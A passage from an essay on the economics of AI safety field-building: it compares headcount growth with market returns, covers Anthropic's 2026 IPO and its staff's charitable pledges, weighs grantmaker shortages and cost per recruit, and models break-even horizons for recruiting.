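The true growth rate is probably between 17% and 40%. The 71% figure is the least believable, because nearly 300 of the 489 non-technical FTEs are at organizations that already existed in 2022.

The fitted 30% growth rate for non-technical work doesn't deserve much weight either. McAleese found that a straight line fitted those data well, but linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025 does average 30% a year, but those 10 are DeepMind's current governance staff, counted as if they had been there since the company was founded.

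The method also makes the latest growth look slow. One reader thought the curves were starting to level off in 2025, as in logistic growth, and McAleese replied that the year wasn't over yet. Organizations founded in 2025 are also still small, while those founded in 2023 have had two years to hire, and the method counts all of those hires as if they had been there since 2023.

80,000 Hours gives a much higher figure because it starts from a few dozen people in 2017. The 3,000% growth it reports over eight years comes to 54% a year. McAleese's 2025 lists count 224 FTEs in 2017, and growth from that base is 22% a year.

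### Shares over the same years

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 23% a year, from about 3,586 at the end of September 2022 to 6,688 three years later. With dividends added and inflation subtracted, the return was about 21% a year, so a donor who put $1 million in an index fund at the start had nearly $1.8 million in real terms by the end. AI safety nearly tripled over those three years by the published totals, but the index fund grew as fast as McAleese's curve for technical researchers and faster than the 17% from the lists.

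Starting in September 2022 makes share returns look high, because the market was then close to the bottom of a bad year. From its peak in January 2022 to September 2025, the index rose by only 9% a year. Over the fifteen years that McAleese's curves cover, it returned about 12% a year after inflation, including dividends, while technical headcount grew by 21% a year. The field therefore grew faster than shares over the long run, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 40% and 5%.

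### Anthropic's rise and the fall in AI shares

Some AI safety donors held a stake in Anthropic, which did far better than the index. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, the month of McAleese's count. A private funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion. It went public in November at $83 a share, about 41% more than investors had paid in May, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) reported a share price of $112.71 on December 2 and a company value of about $2 trillion.

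This is an elevenfold rise in fifteen months. Each shareholder gained less than that, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. Even so, a donor who sold Anthropic shares in September 2025 to pay for field-building gave up several times what the sale raised. To match the shares, the grants would have had to bring in several times their cost in little more than a year, and no programme has shown it can do that.

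But Anthropic is a poor benchmark because, like the most successful fields, it is chosen with hindsight. In 2022, donors would have had to spread their money over many AI companies or take a large risk on one. Early shareholders could also lose their stake for other reasons. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) names two individuals among the company's notable investors, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. The bankruptcy estate of FTX, Bankman-Fried's company, sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors, before most of the rise in their value.

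Other AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. They were already faltering when Anthropic went public, according to Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026). Companies that supply AI chips and data centres were still losing value on November 25, as Deutscher reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026).

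A donor whose AI shares lost a quarter of their value would need about six years of 5% annual returns to recover the loss. Donors with broader holdings have done well so far. The S&P 500 was at about 7,409 in early December, 11% higher than at the time of McAleese's count.

Anthropic's shares have gone up and down but are well above their starting price. They fell 8.5% on November 20, their first full day of trading, according to Almazora. Five days later they rose even though the suppliers' shares fell, Deutscher reported. A donor can't rely on Anthropic's shares continuing to do better than its suppliers', since all of these companies depend on demand for AI.

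Index funds won't fully protect donors from this risk. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds that track the index will have to hold it, so donors with money in those funds will own a little of Anthropic.

### Why headcount growth is not a return

AI safety's growth rate doesn't measure what donors' money produced, because donors add new money every year and people also join the field for reasons unrelated to donors.

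ChatGPT came out two months after McAleese's first count and made AI a subject that ambitious people wanted to work on. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. That is growth of at least 88% a year, far faster than any plausible growth in jobs. Adding a label to a profile is easy, so the increase mostly measures how fashionable the subject has become.

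Governments also hired. In McAleese's lists, organizations started since 2022 have 438 FTEs. Of these, 135 are at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where taxpayers pay the salaries. Companies account for more of the growth, including 29 FTEs at Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally.

Earlier field-building may deserve some credit for these jobs. 80,000 Hours argues that concern about AI safety led governments to set up the British and American institutes, and new institutes need people who already know the subject. If so, a count of nonprofit jobs understates the effect of the grants that trained those people. But a government that wanted an AI institute after ChatGPT could probably have staffed much of it from universities and the civil service.

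80,000 Hours accepts that some of the field's growth came from public interest in AI, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate effort. Its main evidence is Coefficient Giving's survey of career influences, which can't show who would have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours is also a field-building organization that Coefficient Giving funds. Its view is plausible, but "not nearly as much" could mean that field-building caused a third of the growth or nearly all of it.

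### What each added person cost

A rough cost per added person shows why that share matters. If a field of 1,100 FTEs grows by 25%, a rate in the lower half of the plausible range, it adds 275 people in a year. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says Coefficient Giving's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is about $545,000 for each added person.

The table shows how this figure changes with the assumptions. Its annual returns are calculated from costs by assuming that each person's work is worth $100,000 a year more than it costs, as in the earlier example of a new researcher, and that everyone stays for ten years.

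| Assumption | People added | Cost of each | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 25%, all due to the team's grants | 275 | $545,000 | 13% |
| Growth of 17% instead | 187 | $802,000 | 4% |
| Growth of 40% instead | 440 | $341,000 | 27% |
| Growth of 25% in a field twice as large as the count | 550 | $273,000 | 35% |
| Growth of 25%, one-third of it due to the grants | 92 | $1.6 million | −8% |

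All five rows are consistent with what is known about the field, and their returns range from a heavy loss to seven times the market benchmark. The value of each person's work is at least as uncertain as its cost. If each person's work were worth $200,000 a year more than it costs, the return in the first row would be about 35%, and even the last row would show a gain.

The average also leaves out a good deal on both sides:

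- Other funders, companies and governments spent money on recruiting and training too, so the full cost per person is higher.
- Some of the team's grants support people already in the field, or address risks other than AI. Some pay for university groups whose members won't look for jobs for several years. The cost of bringing in this year's recruits is lower for that reason.
- The 275 is a net figure. If a tenth of the field leaves each year, it takes 385 recruits to grow by 275, at about $390,000 each, but they also stay for less time.
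- McAleese's technical list includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly support other people's research. A grant that pays for their staff raises the headcount without directly adding a researcher.

Even the lowest figure in the table is many times what BlueDot and AI Safety Camp appear to have spent on each person they recruited. Those programmes may be unusually cheap, but their estimates include only their own costs. A recruit may also have needed a university group, a conference and a fellowship before getting a job, and the $150 million covers many programmes of each kind.

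Spending is rising as well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving across all causes rose by more than 50% in 2025. Suppose field-building grants rise by half in a year, from $150 million to $225 million, and headcount grows by 25% in both years. The second year then adds 344 people instead of 275. The extra $75 million adds only 69 more people, at about $1.1 million each, twice the first year's average. The headcount growth rate alone wouldn't show that each dollar was adding fewer people.

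### Growth beside AI development

AI safety can grow quickly and still fall behind the work of making AI more capable. A reader commenting on McAleese's post estimated that the number of people doing capabilities work grows by 30% to 40% a year. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, a more than threefold increase in staff at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling of yearly machine learning papers roughly every two years, or 41% a year. These are rough indicators, since many OpenAI employees work in sales or support and the number of researchers may not grow at the same rate as the number of papers.

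If AI development grows by 35% a year and technical safety by 21%, safety's size relative to development falls by 42% in five years. If safety instead grows by 40% a year, its relative size rises by 20%. McAleese's count is therefore too uncertain to show whether safety is catching up or falling behind, although 80,000 Hours thinks the industry is growing faster than safety in both staff and funding.

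McAleese thought absolute numbers matter too. According to estimates McAleese got from ChatGPT, the Human Genome Project needed about 3,000 researchers, and other large technical projects needed similar numbers. A field of 1,100 would reach 3,000 in a little over five years at 21% a year, or in three years at 40%. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Which measure matters more depends on the work. A better method for detecting deception in AI models is useful however many engineers the companies employ, but testing every new model takes more work as the number of models grows.

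The ratio of safety researchers to AI developers is also too lenient a test of a training programme. If there is one safety researcher for every twenty developers, a programme that sends ten graduates into safety and ninety into AI development improves the ratio, because it adds one safety researcher for every nine developers. A donor who thinks faster AI development is dangerous would consider that programme very harmful.

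A donor who invests money now to fund a fixed share of the people working on AI later needs that money to grow as fast as the industry. An index fund would have fallen short of the industry's growth of 30% to 40% a year, even in the three very good years to September 2025.

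## Expected AI fortunes and short horizons: the argument from late 2025 to 2026

From late 2025, donors had a new reason to pay for field-building early, and it didn't depend on how fast the field was growing. Anthropic's staff were about to become very rich, and many of them cared about the same causes as existing AI safety donors. If much more money is coming, the shortage will be of people and organizations that can use it well. Soares had made a similar argument for MIRI in 2015, when he expected large funders to make each later dollar less useful. Ten years later, people could see where the money would come from and roughly when.

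### A 9% increase now or a 1% increase next year

Jeff Kaufman usually gives away half of what he earns, but in December 2025 he was considering giving some of his savings too. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) explains the idea with an example. Suppose other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He can give it all now or give half in each year. The $100,000 he could give in either year would raise this year's funding by 9%, or next year's by only 1%.

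The advantage of giving now depends on how quickly extra dollars do less good as the charity's budget grows. If every 1% added to the budget does the same amount of good, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year. If the charity's output grows with the square root of its budget, the money does three times as much good this year, and no ordinary investment triples in a year. But if the charity could use its ten-millionth dollar as well as its first, Kaufman should invest the money and give later.

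Kaufman thought this unlikely, because he had run a research programme and knew that expanding one takes time. He therefore especially favoured donations that prepare organizations to use more money. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it.

A large funder could weaken this argument by acting on it. If Coefficient Giving moved enough of its own spending forward, an extra dollar would do about as much good in either year, and small donors would gain nothing by giving sooner. Coefficient Giving did speed up, and Smith reported in September 2026 that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes. But it was short of grantmaking staff, so it probably didn't remove the whole advantage of giving sooner.

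Kaufman himself worried that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares, or that they might want to fund other things. When he wrote, a prediction market's median date for the company's listing was June 2027, and there was talk of a $300 billion valuation. Anthropic listed seven months before the median date, at about five times that valuation. It is still uncertain what the new donors will fund.

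### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's listing created four possible sources of donations. The table is based on figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), with every amount converted to the IPO price of $83 per share.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
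| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Pledges by the seven cofounders | $112 billion | Up to a year after the listing |

The first three add up to about $136 billion. A change of $1 in the share price adds or removes $1.6 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI from its main funder in all of 2026. The price fell below $83 within a week, according to Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). On December 4 it briefly reached $124.17, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That was 33 cents short of the level at which Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company, worth about $42 billion, to the fund.

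OpenAI's foundation and staff may give large sums too. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away $37 billion a year. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith there was "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

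Much of this money will go to other causes. Canelakes lists $440 million in recent commitments by Anthropic itself: $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and only $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company's gifts are a poor guide to what its staff will do. But even a small share would matter, since a twentieth of $37 billion is $1.85 billion a year.

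### Too few people to give it away

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said it expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, its main funder. It was also advising dozens of other donors, some with billions to give. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money usually sat in an account for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and this time it extended the application deadline because too few had applied.

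The $30 million figure is plausible. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Bergal's team, which had 11 people, as a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for AI grants. That implies about 33 grantmakers in total, or about $30 million per grantmaker if they give away $1 billion. To give away another $1.85 billion at the same rate, funders would need about 60 more grantmakers.

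But a grantmaker who moves $30 million adds less than $30 million in value, because without that person the money would earn interest and be spent later. If work loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumed, and the money earns 5%, $30 million spent a year late does as much good as $25.2 million spent now. The extra grantmaker has saved the equivalent of $4.8 million. That is still a lot for one person's work, and it would be more if the backlog kept growing and delayed the money by several years.

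The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether there was a shortage. He could immediately name five organizations that could put another $10 million to good use, among them MATS and Apollo. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, which takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two looking into organizations and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

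Coefficient Giving replied that a good organization may lack money because it is trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or because its plans are useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for a grant. It may also have found a use for more money only recently, or be waiting for someone to review its request. Most of the new staff's time would in any case go into finding gaps in the field and persuading people to start organizations to fill them. That takes much longer per dollar than answering applications, which is how the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes nearly all its grants.

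I think this largely answers Alexander, but it also narrows the shortage to people who can start something new and people who can find them. Hiring more grantmakers would shorten the queue, but it wouldn't make a weak project good enough to fund. If many projects fall just below Coefficient Giving's standard, it could spend more by lowering that standard, but it has decided that the money will do more good elsewhere or later.

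The two sides also disagreed about who could do the job. Alexander had earlier heard from a Coefficient Giving staff member that it needed people with perhaps six years' experience, and he complained that organizations beg for help and then turn away thousands of clever applicants. Coefficient Giving answered that its generalist roles often suit new graduates, and gave four examples of early-career hires who had directed a lot of money in their first 18 months. But without more managers, it could hire only a limited number of beginners. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, so a wider search might ease the shortage a little.

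### Preparing before the money arrives

Bergal argued in 2026 that many recent hires at the larger safety organizations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring people into the field. One reader connected this to the AI fortunes, arguing that once money is plentiful, the supply of good people and projects will be the limit. Field-building produces both but takes time to set up, so on this view it should start before the money arrives.

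The gap Bergal sees in value between field-building and technical research has narrowed. In 2021, Bergal worked half-time on technical research grants and half-time on field-building, and came to think the field-building team was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Bergal now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were, but that field-building is still badly underrated. If donors keep adding money to field-building, the gap will probably continue to narrow.

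Potential founders also worry about their careers if a project fails. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving insure chosen founders by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and couldn't find another decent job. That could cost up to $300,000 per founder, but the reader thought most would soon find work.

Charities outside AI are also preparing. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, who need mobile phones to receive it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that GiveDirectly had arranged investment in a supply chain for many more phones, at about $15 each. AI safety has a harder task because it needs experienced mentors, who can't be ordered from a supplier.

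By May 2026, some people in the field were calling for "unhobbled" donors, who would give before the large fortunes arrived, back untested projects and pay for political work. Promising projects often waited three to six months for existing funders to decide. New large funders would at first choose among organizations that already existed, so the people who had paid to start those organizations would largely determine the options.

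Small donors can also give money that large ones can't replace. An American can give a political candidate at most $7,000 directly, so a thousand donors can provide $7 million where a billionaire can provide $7,000. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, can't take money from OpenAI's foundation without losing its independence.

These are good reasons for some donors to move quickly, but they don't help a donor choose the right projects. In the urn model, early choices have lasting effects whether or not they were wise, and a donor who decides in a week is likely to make more mistakes than one who takes three months. The argument for seeding many small projects also depends on later funders being able to tell which ones worked.

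Supporters of the idea suggested that Anthropic staff borrow against their future donations. Unlike the donors Hurford had in mind in 2013, somebody with valuable shares could repay the loan, provided the shares hold their value and the company's rules allow it. A donor could also give to AI safety now in exchange for another donor's promise to support the first donor's favourite cause later.

### If the pledges fail, or other donors would have paid

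The cofounders' pledges are the least secure. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the cofounders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds have given up the money, but no rule requires them to pass it on to a charity by a set date. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thought AI donors might feel more urgency.

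This uncertainty only slightly weakens Kaufman's case for giving early. Suppose that, in his example, every 1% added to the charity's budget does equal good, and that the charity gets another $1 million next year if the big donors don't appear. Kaufman should then hold back half his money, invested at 5%, only if he thinks the chance that they don't appear is above about 86%. The threshold is this high because he would lose most of his impact by waiting if they do appear, but very little by giving early if they don't.

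The risk is greater for an organization that expands because it expects the money. If it trains 200 people for jobs that never open, those people face the same sudden stop that young scientists faced after the NIH doubling. A donor who wants to prepare the field for more money could reduce this risk by also paying for a reserve to cover the next year or two.

If the new donors do appear, they may pay to recruit the same people, in which case early recruitment only brings those people in sooner. If a recruit would otherwise have joined two years later, and each year of work is worth $100,000 more than it costs, the early donor has gained $200,000. That easily justifies spending $30,000, the top of the range for AI Safety Camp, but not $545,000, the average for the field's growth in 2025. The head start is worth more if the recruit spends those two years learning to lead a team, because the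 new donors will want to hire team leaders and few will be available.

More money could also go into higher pay. If funders tripled their spending on staff while the number of people grew by 40%, pay per person would more than double. Goolsbee found this effect in government research, and AI safety organizations already compete with AI companies for some of the same people. If competition among funders raises a researcher's pay by $80,000 a year, the researcher receives four-fifths of that $100,000 gain. Recruiting early would help keep pay down, but most of the savings would go to other donors.

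### How many years recruiting needs

All of this assumes there is enough time left for recruits to be useful. Suppose someone can do direct work for H years before AI systems take over the field's work, or before the outcome is settled in some other way. They would complete H years of work. If they instead spend the first year winning a recruit as able as themselves, they have H − 1 years left for direct work. The recruit trains for a year and then works for H − 2 years. The total is:

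(H − 1) + (H − 2) = 2H − 3

This is more than H only if H is above three. With five years left, recruiting produces seven years of work instead of five, but with two years left it produces one instead of two. If there is a 50% chance that the recruit would have joined anyway, only half of the recruit's work counts and the break-even point rises to four years. In general:

break-even horizon = recruiting time + training time + (recruiting time ÷ counterfactual share)

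| Time to win a recruit | Training time | Counterfactual share | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 100% | 3 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 50% | 4 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50% | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 25% | 6 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 50% | 7 years |
| 3 months | 1 year | 50% | 1.75 years |

The time it takes to recruit someone matters most because it counts twice, since the recruiter does less other work and the recruit starts later. Wage's figure of two years per recruit seemed quick in 2012, but it makes recruiting a poor choice for anyone who expects to have only five years.

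A donor who pays others to recruit can do the same calculation in money. If a recruit needs a year's training and then adds $100,000 a year more than the work costs, a recruit who costs $30,000 to bring in pays off after 1.3 years. One who costs $545,000 takes almost six and a half years. So if time is very short, a cheap programme can still make sense, but spending at the field's 2025 average would not.

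Bergal tells people who expect transformative AI soon that training is often quick. Bergal has seen many people, including some university students, become useful less than a year after getting involved. Short horizons would mainly weaken the case for programmes for high school students, and one reader said that even these students sometimes take less than a year. Shlegeris likewise told Bergal that each year goes somewhat better because of field-building done in that year or the one before.

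The careers Bergal describes suggest that whether field-building compounds faster than invested capital depends on which event is counted as the start. Apollo's founder received a book about AI risk in his first week of university in 2015, but began safety research only in 2022. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo. MATS therefore appears to work within months, although Apollo came about eight years after the book. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before helping to teach a course at Redwood. The course led to an internship there, but he had already learned practical machine learning at college. With a short horizon, it is therefore better to recruit people who already have most of the skills.

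Cutting training from a year to six months also brings the break-even point forward by only six months. Recruits' ability to keep up with AI matters more. One commenter worried that half of new entrants may never catch up with AI systems' research ability. If that half contributes nothing, and half of the others would have joined anyway, only a quarter of the recruits' work counts, and the break-even horizon is six years. The commenter expected AI to surpass top experts in 2028, which was too soon to break even on a year of recruiting, even if every recruit caught up. But the commenter thought the problem was much smaller in policy and communications, where people may stay useful for longer.

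A short horizon therefore strengthens the case for giving now but weakens the case for spending the money on recruitment. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. If a programme then waits three to six months for a grant and takes a year to train its recruits, they start work in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. A donor who expects AI to surpass the experts by then should mostly fund people who can already do the work.

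Few people can be that sure of the date. If there is an even chance of having two years or ten, and half of a recruit's work counts, spending a year recruiting produces seven years of work on average, against six from direct work, though it produces less in the short case. However, each year of work may matter more if AI arrives early, as Cotton-Barratt argued. If a year of work is worth three times as much in the short case, the two choices are equal. Above that, direct work is better.
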